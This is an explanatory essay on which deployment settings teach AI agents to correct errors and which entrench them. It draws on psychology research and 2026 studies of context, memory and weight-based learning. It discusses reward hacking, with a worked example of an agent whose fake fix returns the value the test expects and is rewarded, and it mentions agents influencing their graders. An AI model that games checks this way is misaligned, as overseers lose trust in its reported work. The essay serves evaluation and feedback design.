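# Which deployment environments teach AI agents to correct their errors, and which entrench them

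## What makes experience teach people well or badly

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps through tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and reconcile accounts, and increasingly let them learn from that work. Feedback is information about how an action turned out that can change what the agent does later. For example, a coding agent gets test results, and a support agent gets the customer's next message, which may be a complaint. The deployment setting is the software, people and tasks the agent works with, and the feedback they produce.

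Whoever runs an agent has to decide whether it should learn from a given setting, because working there might improve the agent or only make it more confident. The two can look the same for months. An agent that has learned to repair a class of bugs and one that has learned to get past the test suite both close more tickets, and both may sound more confident. Psychologists have asked much the same question about human professionals since the 1950s, and their answer depends more on the work environment than on the person.

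The reward is the score that training pushes a model to increase. The verifier is the test suite, program, model or person that decides whether work counts as correct. It makes a false positive when it accepts wrong work and a false negative when it rejects correct work. These mistakes may be random errors, which are unrelated to anything the agent did, or systematic errors, which follow a pattern in the task or the output that the agent may learn to trigger or avoid. Many verifiers check only a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of the result someone wants, such as whether an edit was accepted rather than whether the code works. An agent is reward hacking when it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, for example by rewriting a failing test so that it passes.

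"Surer of itself" also needs a measure, and the usual one is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, gives the standard test. If someone assigns a probability of 80% to each of a set of statements, they are well calibrated if 80% turn out true, overconfident if 70% do, and underconfident if 95% do. The test needs many statements, because a single false one made at 70% confidence proves nothing. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated. The review therefore separates calibration from resolution, the ability to sort the likelier cases from the less likely.

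### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is a good short account of when experience produces skill. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment failed, while Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuition worked, starting with the commanders of firefighting crews. After comparing their views for several years, they found that they agreed on most of the important points.

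Both start from Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation reminds a person of something stored in memory, which provides the answer. If that is right, skilled intuition requires two things. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning things a person could in principle identify that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

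Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the cues they had used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock picking fails the condition on cues. If public information predicted a share's future price, buyers would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. Long-term political forecasting appears to fail the same condition. In Philip Tetlock's study, which ran for about fifteen years, expert forecasters did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

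A cue can be valid without predicting the outcome every time. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because good play reliably improves the odds, even though good players lose many hands. So a learner can still become skilled in a setting where individual outcomes are unpredictable, if they see enough of them.

A learner cannot tell from its own confidence whether the conditions held. Kahneman and Klein argue that correct and faulty intuitions feel the same. Confidence tends to depend on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can produce great certainty. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He knew from the training school's statistics that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt with each new candidate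 that he could tell how the man would do. He later called this the illusion of validity. The practical advice is to evaluate a judgment by its history, examining first the environment and then the judge's chance to learn it. For someone assessing an agent, this means auditing the setting before giving any weight to how confident the agent sounds.

The advice applies to individual tasks, because a profession is a poor unit of analysis. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that expert performance depends on the characteristics of the task, which earlier research had largely neglected. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court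 judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Those who performed well tend to judge things that change little and then learn the result, while those who performed poorly mostly have to predict what people will do.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some tasks of a job but not others, and they believe it is the norm among professionals. An auditor may be expert on accounts receivable but weak on signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman thinks such professionals become overconfident because ample feedback on short-term tasks gives them some justified confidence, which then spreads to long-term judgments, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. Klein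 gives engineers and weather forecasters as counterexamples. They work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, and they often refuse to judge matters outside their field.

A coding agent's skill could easily end up fractionated, meaning strong in some parts of the job and weak in others. The agent learns within seconds whether its code compiles, but it may never learn whether its design made the next year's changes harder. A good record on compilation is very little evidence of good design, and a single rating of the agent would hide the difference.

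Machines may be able to learn in environments whose cues are too weak for people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinicians, with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and the humans did better in 8. Most of these tasks offered only weak cues, which people have trouble detecting and more trouble applying consistently. An agent that trains on a hundred thousand logged outcomes might likewise pick up regularities too faint for any employee to notice. It is uncertain how far the comparison holds, because a language model, unlike a formula, can give different answers to the same question. More data also helps only where the feedback is accurate. Kahneman and Klein make the same exception for people, who will usually find a simple, valid cue unless the feedback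 misleads them.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called misleading learning environments "wicked". His leading example is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. The physician believed that the disease changed the look of the tongue, so he went along the ward feeling patients' tongues and predicting who would fall ill. His predictions always came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them with typhoid.

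His feedback was excellent by most ordinary standards, since it was fairly quick, unmistakable and plentiful. More practice would have made him more certain and more dangerous. He could have discovered his error by making predictions from patients' tongues without touching them, but his method never produced that evidence.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, define a kind learning environment as one in which feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the actions responsible for them. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, compare the kindest environments to a video game, where the rules are regular, results are immediate, and failure does so little harm that players experiment.

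Hogarth and colleagues then make the idea more precise by distinguishing the learning setting, where people acquire information, from the target setting, where they use it. Statistical inference usually assumes a random sample from the one population it is used to describe, but people who learn from experience deal with two settings that may differ. A learning setting is kind to the extent that it matches the target setting, so its kindness depends on where the information will be used.

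The running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants. The manager learns from past hires how test scores relate to performance and applies this to new candidates. The list below gives six forms that the match between the learning situation and the new one can take, with invented counterparts for a coding agent.

| Case | Learning setting and target setting | The personnel manager | A coding agent |
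|---|---|---|---|
| A, kind | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | It practises on puzzles with an exact checker and later meets puzzles of the same kind |
| B, kind | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | A few tests fail at random, whatever the code |
| C, wicked | The learning setting lacks part of the target setting | Low scorers never got the job, so nobody knows how they would have done | It sees outcomes only for the changes that reviewers chose to merge |
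| D, wicked | The target setting is only a part of the learning setting | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed | Another tool now takes the easy bugs, and only hard ones reach the agent |
| E, wicked | They overlap, with a systematic distortion | New hires get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, that lifts their performance | Engineers quietly repair its changes before release, and the release works |
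| F, wicked | They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance | It judges its changes by how thorough the accompanying explanation sounds |

Case C is an example of selective feedback, where learners get feedback on only some actions, often depending on what they chose to do. The gaps in feedback can also build up over time. People who drop a good option after one bad result never discover that it was good, a pattern known as the hot stove effect.

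Case B differs from the cases below it in what more data will do. Random errors average out as the sample grows, but under a systematic mismatch a larger sample may bring no improvement, and the learner grows more certain of the wrong relationship. Prediction quality doesn't separate the cases, because a very noisy kind environment can support worse predictions than a mildly wicked one, as Hogarth and colleagues point out. A deployer who responds to every doubt about feedback by collecting more of it is assuming case B.

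Some mismatches come from the world, as when the applicants change, and others from the learner's own actions, as with the typhoid physician. A changing environment can still be kind if the learner can infer the pattern of change from experience, as people do with the seasons. People mostly ignore mismatches and apply what they learned directly to the new case. Hogarth and colleagues are fairly forgiving of this habit, since even a statistician would not know quite how to correct for observations that are missing altogether.

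The framework's inventors state that it covers the match of information between the two settings but not how people combine that information. A kind environment is therefore necessary for accurate judgment but not sufficient. This makes the framework useful for diagnosing errors. If a learner goes wrong in a kind environment, the fault lies with the learner, and a better model or a different training method may correct it, whereas in a wicked environment a more capable learner may learn the wrong lesson sooner.

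### Forecasters and physicians

If the environment matters this much, professionals in kind settings should be better than others at judging how much they know. People in general are usually overconfident. Larrick and Feiler report that predictions people make with 90% confidence are correct roughly 70% of the time. People do worse when they estimate quantities. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that when people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside.

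Weather forecasters are the well-known exception. The US National Weather Service has published rain forecasts as probabilities across the country since 1965, which gave researchers a long run of forecasts to check. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed results from routine forecasts and experiments and concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Larrick and Feiler give the best-known figure from this work, which is that when forecasters announced a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

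Forecasting a temperature range is a harder test than forecasting rain, a yes-or-no event that forecasters judge every day. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler asked four experienced forecasters for ranges for the coming maximum or minimum temperature, each with a probability that the temperature would fall inside. The experiment compared ranges of variable width with ranges of fixed width. Ordinary subjects do badly at this kind of task. *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, which summarizes such experiments, reports that the forecasters' ranges were precise and also reliable, meaning that the stated probabilities matched how often the temperature fell inside. Four people is a small group, but the result agrees with the much larger record on rain.

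Several features of the job could explain this. Forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, the definition of rain stays the same, and they repeat the exercise for years. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, add that forecasters have a great deal of data and statistical models to work from, and constant practice in expressing their doubt as a number. They also mention that forecasters, unlike the typhoid physician, cannot influence the outcome they predict.

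Physicians judging pneumonia have a harder time. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a reprint of a 1981 study, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) collected judgments from doctors at an outpatient clinic as they treated patients who might have the disease. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they responded sensibly to how informative different symptoms were and appeared to use the base rate, the overall frequency of the disease, correctly. Their resolution was better than their calibration, since they had a fair sense of which patients were more likely to be ill even though their estimates were too high.

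A companion paper, *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981), examines what these doctors could have learned from. They relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order one for every patient who had it. Suppose a doctor orders X-rays mainly for patients with a fever. Some of those X-rays show pneumonia, so fever looks like a good sign of the disease. Patients who have pneumonia without a fever go home without an X-ray, so the doctor doesn't see them as evidence against relying on fever. The clinic's data fitted this pattern. Doctors preferred the signs that seemed to go with pneumonia among the patients they had chosen to X-ray, even though other signs predicted the disease better across all cases. This is an example of case C. Even if every X-ray result was accurate, the doctors would still learn the wrong lesson,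 because their own choices determined which results existed.

Later evidence suggests that the problem has lasted. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* gave practitioners written cases and compared their answers with the medical literature. Practitioners put the chance of pneumonia after a negative X-ray at 50%, while the evidence supports 10% to 19%. After a positive X-ray, attending physicians put it at 95%, while the evidence supports 46% to 65%, according to AuntMinnie's trade press report on the research, *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*.

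The contrast between the two professions is suggestive but falls well short of an experiment, since nobody assigned people at random to forecasting or medicine. Doctors also face worse consequences for missing a pneumonia than for suspecting too many, so some of the overestimate may reflect caution. The X-ray study is stronger evidence for the role of feedback because it links a specific gap in what the doctors saw to a specific error in what they believed.

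Training studies also give some support. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people in calibration, and they improved on the training task. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, as one would expect if calibration, like skill, belongs to particular tasks. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that someone who knows the outcomes of all earlier events before making each new assessment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent of one another, which is a strong condition.

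### Why confidence survives bad judgment

Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth asked in 1978 why people who are often wrong fail to notice, and Wright and colleagues summarize the obstacles they found. People seldom look for evidence that would contradict them. They rely on unaided memory to record and retrieve outcomes. And when they act on a judgment, they see only what follows from that action, not what would have happened if they had acted differently.

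A manager who never sees how rejected applicants would have done can come to trust a worthless hiring test. Suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 50 of them would do well in it. The manager hires the 20 top scorers. By chance, 10 of them would succeed unaided, and good mentoring helps another 4 succeed. The manager sees 14 successes in 20 hires and concludes that the test picks good employees 70% of the time. Of the 80 rejected applicants, 40 would also have done well, but they work elsewhere, where the manager doesn't see them succeed. Each round of hiring adds more apparent confirmation of the test.

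Einhorn's example is a waiter too busy to serve everyone properly. The waiter guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. Those customers then tip badly, and the waiter takes this as proof of being a good judge of customers.

Not all of this applies to agents. The problem of memory is at least partly fixable, since software can log every outcome and retrieve it exactly. But the missing outcomes result from the setting, and a perfect log of 20 hires contains nothing about the other 80 applicants. An agent that sends the hard tickets to a human and keeps the easy ones is in roughly the same position as the waiter.

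People can also fail to learn from good feedback. Wright and colleagues describe a study by Wagenaar and Keren of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands every working week. The dealers were no better calibrated than lay people on how often certain kinds of hand occur. Wagenaar and Keren attribute this to a lack of motivation to attend to the outcomes.

Feedback can make people perform worse even when they pay attention to it. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996) pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism explained the split. Kluger and DeNisi favor the explanation that feedback helps less as it draws attention away from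 the task and towards the self. That mechanism has no obvious counterpart in a language model, and it would be a mistake to assume one. But since feedback can be worse than none, whoever adds a feedback channel should measure performance with it and without it.

### What to ask of a setting

Wright and colleagues recommend analysing a task before trusting anyone's probabilities about it. They would ask whether the judge has had feedback to learn from, how long that feedback takes to arrive, whether the judge's own actions affect the outcome, and whether an external standard exists to check against. Agents call for similar questions, but the first should be whether feedback from one task can affect the next. A person may learn from an outcome just by seeing it, whereas an agent may act on a correction for the rest of a task and then start the next one without it, unless someone has built a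 way to carry it over.

- Where does the feedback go? It may stay in the context, the text in front of the model during one task; it may enter a memory that later tasks can read; or it may change the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.
- How often is the feedback wrong, and do the errors follow a pattern that the agent could learn?
- When does it arrive, and does the early signal agree with the outcome that people care about in the end?
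- Which cases produce no feedback at all, and do the agent's own choices determine which ones?
- Does the scoring take account of confidence, so that a confident wrong answer costs more than an admission of doubt?
- Can the agent influence the feedback, by changing the outcome it predicted or by winning over whoever grades the work?

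## Find where the feedback goes: context, memory or weights

Suppose a coding agent runs a test and it fails. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, adds the error message to the context, and the agent reads it before its next step. The agent may also write a note about the mistake to look up in later sessions. Months later, the company may train a new version of the model on logs that include this session. Depending on what the company has built, the failed test can affect the next command, the next hundred sessions or everything the model later does.

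The first check on a deployment setting is to trace each signal from the event to whatever it changes, including what records the signal, what reads that record, and when. Some signals never reach the agent. For example, a thumbs-down button may feed a dashboard that only product managers read, so the agent learns nothing from it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026), a survey of methods that improve agents through language, distinguishes feedback by how long its effects last.

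An error in the feedback does different damage on each of the three routes: the context, a memory and the weights.

| Route | How long an error lasts | How far it spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends or the harness removes the text | One task, plus any files or messages the agent produced in it | Edit the transcript or start a new session |
| Memory | Until someone removes the note and everything the agent derived from it | Every later task that retrieves it, including other agents' tasks if they share the store | Delete the note, then look for runs and notes that it influenced |
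| Weights | Until further training reverses it or the company restores an earlier version | Potentially every task and every user of the model | Restore the earlier weights, which also discards the good lessons learned since |

An evaluator can test whether feedback lasts beyond the context by correcting the agent on a task it has failed, then giving it the same task in a new session. The task needs several runs both before and after the correction, because a language model sometimes succeeds by luck. If the success rate has not changed, the correction probably didn't last beyond the session in which it was given.

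### Text in the current session

On the first route, the agent writes an action such as a tool call, and the harness runs it and adds the action and its result to the transcript. The model reads the transcript before it writes the next action. Its weights don't change. Designers assume that a model that has just read an error message will be less likely to repeat the same call.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption on six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, and found the opposite. The study's measure, corrective gain, compares the probability of writing the failed call before the attempt and after the failure:

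$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

Here $C$ is the context before the attempt, $a$ is the failed call, $o$ is the error message, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to writing that call. $G$ is positive if the error message makes the model less likely to repeat the call. It was negative for all six models. In a simulated office with twelve tools, it averaged −17.38 over a whole call, or about −1.03 for each token (a piece of a word), which multiplies the odds of writing each token again by about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

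A model that always writes its most probable next token would have written the failed call word for word in 19% of cases on average after seeing it fail, against 0% before. The rate after seeing the failure was between 27% and 43% for the three SmolLM2 models, and between 0% and 3% for the other three. The 0% is partly a result of the design. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, so that every model faced identical cases, and the models had not chosen these calls themselves.

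A model may repeat a failed call because it copies text already in its context or because it misunderstands the error message. To separate these causes, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without reporting whether it had worked. The rise in the probability of repetition under the neutral reply measures copying, and the further change with the real error restored measures the effect of the error's meaning. Copying accounted for 83% of the total. The error's meaning made repetition slightly more likely for tool calls and slightly less likely when the models repaired Python programs, so the models could sometimes use the message.

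This explains why neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably changed the probability of repetition. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Deleting a failed step from the transcript and trying again led to the most repeated mistakes when one of the models worked through 24 tasks on its own. With the usual transcript, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed one, compared with 80% when failed steps were deleted. The model always chose the most probable action, so the same context produced the same mistake, and some randomness in its choices might have helped. Describing the failure reduced repetition to 16%, and blocking the exact text of failed calls reduced it to 8%, but neither change helped the model solve more tasks.

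Within each model family, the effect was weaker in larger models. Gumaan did not test any models close to the size of current frontier models, so the 19% is not an estimate for them. But a company that runs small models can cheaply repeat the measurement on its own tool calls.

Copying is a problem even when the feedback is true. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when it is false. They kept the prompt, the tools and the number of steps fixed and varied only whether the tools returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or none. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 when every search returned the wrong text. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same conditions. In a pilot with a calculator, 83% of arithmetic problems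 were answered correctly when the calculator worked, 52% without its help and 14% when it gave wrong answers.

Persistent misleading feedback was worse than none. When only the first search misled Qwen2.5-7B and later ones returned correct pages, the model recovered to a score of 39.1, well above its score without evidence. It still scored only 9.5 when given wrong pages on a related topic, which are closer to what a poor search engine returns. Warning the model that its tools might be unreliable helped only a little, and filtering out suspicious results helped only when the model could answer reasonably well without them.

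The numbers won't carry over directly to customer complaints or code reviews, because these models are older and a search result is evidence for a task, while complaints and reviews judge finished work. The design is still worth copying, because a company that compares good feedback only with bad feedback can't tell whether its agent would do better with no feedback at all.

### Notes in an external memory

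The second route is memory. When a task ends, the agent or its harness saves either the whole run, with its actions and results, or a lesson drawn from it. When a new task arrives, the agent searches its memory, and the closest entries go into its context. Memory therefore affects the agent through the context, but its contents remain after the session ends.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much an agent can learn this way. Their agent handled 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer, and attempted every task four times. The baseline agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. A second agent learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, which is one bit of information. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The second and third agents wrote notes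 to a store that began empty, under strict rules:

- The agent saves notes only after the conversation has ended and the verdict has arrived. Anything it tries to save earlier stays out of the store, so that a confident mistake cannot enter midway.
- Each conversation produces one main rule, which states a situation and the action to take in it, with product names and amounts copied exactly. After a correction, a program rejects any rule that omits decisive details.
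- An agent that knows only that it failed may record what to avoid, but may not guess at the right action.
- A note may give a reason only if a tool result from that conversation supports it.
- Later notes may not contradict or weaken a verified rule. The one exception lets the agent merge two rules for similar situations that call for different actions.

With Mistral Large, the baseline succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. One-bit verdicts raised this to 10.3%, and corrections raised it to 17.0%. The three agents did about equally well on the first attempt, since the store held nothing useful yet. By the fourth, the agent with corrections solved 23 tasks, up from 9 on the first. The two kinds of feedback differed most on the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. Corrections led to at least one success on 22 of these tasks, and verdicts did so on 5, which makes sense since a verdict of failure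 rules out one course of action but leaves the agent to find a better one. Corrections also helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, raising its success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

The feedback in this experiment had no errors, because the verdicts and corrections came from the benchmark's stored answers. The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which builds Spark, the memory product they tested. Each condition ran only once. The same tasks came back four times, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks. They show how well a memory can work with perfect feedback on recurring tasks, and a real bank should expect it to work less well.

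Imperfect feedback could also make the write rule that protects verified rules from contradiction entrench errors. The protection is sensible if verification is always right. But if a supervisor's correction is wrong, the agent will store it as a verified rule, and the protection will then keep out later notes that could have exposed the error. A company that copies this design needs a way to reopen a rule after repeated failures.

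The contents of a memory store matter more when models share it. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read Claude Sonnet 5's notes, far more than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, also gained from Mistral Large's notes, rising from 24.8% to 31.4%. If correct rules pass so easily between models, wrong ones probably do too.

### How a stored mistake spreads

Agents tend to imitate what they retrieve from memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. If that output was wrong, the agent was likely to repeat the mistake, and the new run then entered memory as another example of it.

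The study compared four policies for adding runs to memory, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The first added nothing to an initial set of examples. The second added every run, the third added runs that a language model judged good, and the fourth added only runs that matched the known right answer.

| Agent's task | Nothing added | Every run | Runs a model approved | Runs that were right |
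|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about hospital records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Identifying network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing new on the first two tasks and made no real difference on the third. An imperfect judge helped a great deal with hospital records but left the driving agent below its starting point. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting examples that had led to poor results in later tasks. This improved all three agents when the judge knew the right answers, but with the language model as judge, it cut the attack detector's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might do less harm, but a company cannot expect much improvement from cleaning a memory with the same unreliable judge it used to fill it.

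Lessons can also spread through an agent's stored runs, which is harder to see. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent retrieves a faulty rule, acts on it and stores the run. When the agent later draws lessons from its stored runs, it may infer the same rule again. Deleting the original rule then leaves the run and the new rule in place.

The direct evidence for this loop is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success, and found that in most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from flagged rules were more often flagged themselves. Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since they lower success and the agent may keep using the same rules on them. A controlled comparison gives better evidence that stored lessons can do harm. For each new task, the agent wrote guidance from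 its past runs, then either discarded it afterwards or kept it for reuse. It did better in all four settings when it discarded the guidance. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. The gap was much smaller for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded 96.0% and 92.7% of the time, respectively.

This seems to conflict with the banking experiment, where stored rules helped. The most likely explanation is that the rules came from different sources and the agents used them on different kinds of tasks. In the more successful banking condition, the agent copied its rules from verified answers and then repeated the same tasks. Wang and colleagues' agents worked out their own rules and then faced new tasks. Both experiments used benchmarks that score outcomes reliably, so reliable scoring is evidently not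 enough for an agent to learn the right lesson. The agent still has to work out which of its actions mattered and when they would work again.

*Hippo* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents, warns that an agent can reach a correct outcome through flawed reasoning, save that reasoning as a lesson and apply it elsewhere. The system therefore compares several attempts at the same task and draws lessons from failures and from successes that came about for the wrong reasons. *GenericAgent* (2026) uses a simpler filter, "No Execution, No Memory", which admits only information that a successful tool run has confirmed and discards guesses and abandoned attempts. This would keep out a file path the agent had imagined, but would still admit a database query that ran without errors and returned the wrong customers.

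### Training that changes the weights

On the third route, a company collects attempts, scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The attempts may come from practice tasks or from real use, as at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools and trains on its users' reactions. The lesson then becomes part of how the model responds, so there is no note for the agent to retrieve or for anyone to inspect.

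Many companies use reinforcement learning for this, which is training by reward. In the group-based form, the model attempts the same task several times, a verifier scores each attempt, and training compares each score with the rest of the group. The best-known version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

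where $n$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. It usually limits how far a single update can go.

Suppose an agent tries five times to fix a bug that crashes a program on empty files. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes the test suite and 0 if it fails.

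| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handled empty files correctly | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | Returned the exact value that the test expects, whatever the file contains | 1 | +1.22 |
| 3 | Handled empty files correctly, but the test server timed out | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | Changed an unrelated function | 0 | −0.82 |
| 5 | Wrote code that does not run | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so a pass gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49 = 1.22. Training therefore strengthens the real fix and the fake one equally, and it discourages the correct work in the third attempt as much as the broken code in the fifth. The formula contains only scores, so the verifier's reasons for them cannot affect the result. The harm over a whole training run depends on how often the verifier is wrong and in what pattern.

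Training reinforces a fake fix most strongly on tasks that the model cannot otherwise solve. If the second attempt had been the only one to pass, the mean would have been 0.2, the standard deviation 0.4, and that attempt's advantage 2.0. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, which reduces this effect. If all five attempts had passed or all five failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

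In the basic method, every token in an attempt also receives the same advantage. If the agent deleted a useful log file on its way to a correct fix, training encourages the deletion along with the fix. Over many varied tasks, such accidents should mostly cancel out, because the agent will delete logs about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones. But training will still reinforce a habit that regularly helps attempts pass.

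A single lesson is harder to remove from weights than from context or memory, but a company can make removal easier by keeping the lesson separate. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) trained a small add-on, called an adapter, after each failure and left the original weights unchanged. The agent reviewed its failed run and wrote up to 24 short practice examples, and training an adapter on them took about a minute and a half. A program then chose which adapter to load for a new task by comparing task descriptions.

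On 165 research questions, the agent's success rate rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. Some of that gain came from trying again, since counting a question as solved if any of three ordinary attempts succeeded raised the rate by 10.9 points. Putting the same reflections into an adapter worked 10.3 points better than putting them into the context. The agent did worse with the wrong adapter than with none, so choosing the right lesson matters as much here as it does with notes. But unloading an adapter immediately restores the original model, which is impossible after thousands of lessons have been mixed into one set of weights.

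Errors can also spread from one route to another. A company may train on logs from sessions in which the agent read a faulty note, so the error can reach the weights even after the note is deleted from memory. To prevent this, the harness has to record which notes each session retrieved, as Wang and colleagues did to trace their rules, so that the company can leave the affected sessions out of training.

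## Test how often, and in what pattern, the feedback is wrong

Once a deployer knows what a signal can change, the next step is to measure how often it is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure. If an agent fails 95% of its tasks, a verifier that rejects everything is right 95% of the time, but the agent learns nothing from it.

Two rates give a better description. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct work that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong work that it accepts. Statisticians call the difference between them Youden's index:

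$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong work equally often, as a coin toss would, has a J of 0. A verifier that accepts wrong work more often than correct work has a negative J.

A high J doesn't guarantee that most passes are correct. Suppose a coding agent gets 20% of its tasks right, and its tests pass 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work, so that J is 0.85. Over 1,000 tasks, the results look like this:

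| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong work | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All work | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Only 190 of the 270 passes, about 70%, are correct. That share depends on how often the agent is right as well as on the tests. With the same tests, it would be a third for an agent that got 5% of its tasks right and 97% for one that got 80% right.

Which figure matters more depends on how the feedback is used. If the agent saves its passing runs to memory, the 70% matters more, because about 30% of the examples it later imitates will be wrong. If the feedback is used to train the agent's weights, J matters more, because training compares attempts at the same task. A correct attempt earns the reward with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so the correct attempt's average lead is the difference between them, J. A more lenient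 verifier that raises both rates by the same amount leaves that lead unchanged.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors, such as a test server timing out, do to group-based reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, the agent gives a wrong answer with probability $p$, which training changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

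where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, training has no direction and the model drifts. Below zero, wrong answers take over. The size of $J$ affects only the speed: at 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would with a perfect verifier. The formula also shows that an agent that never succeeds ($p = 1$) learns nothing, however good the verifier is.

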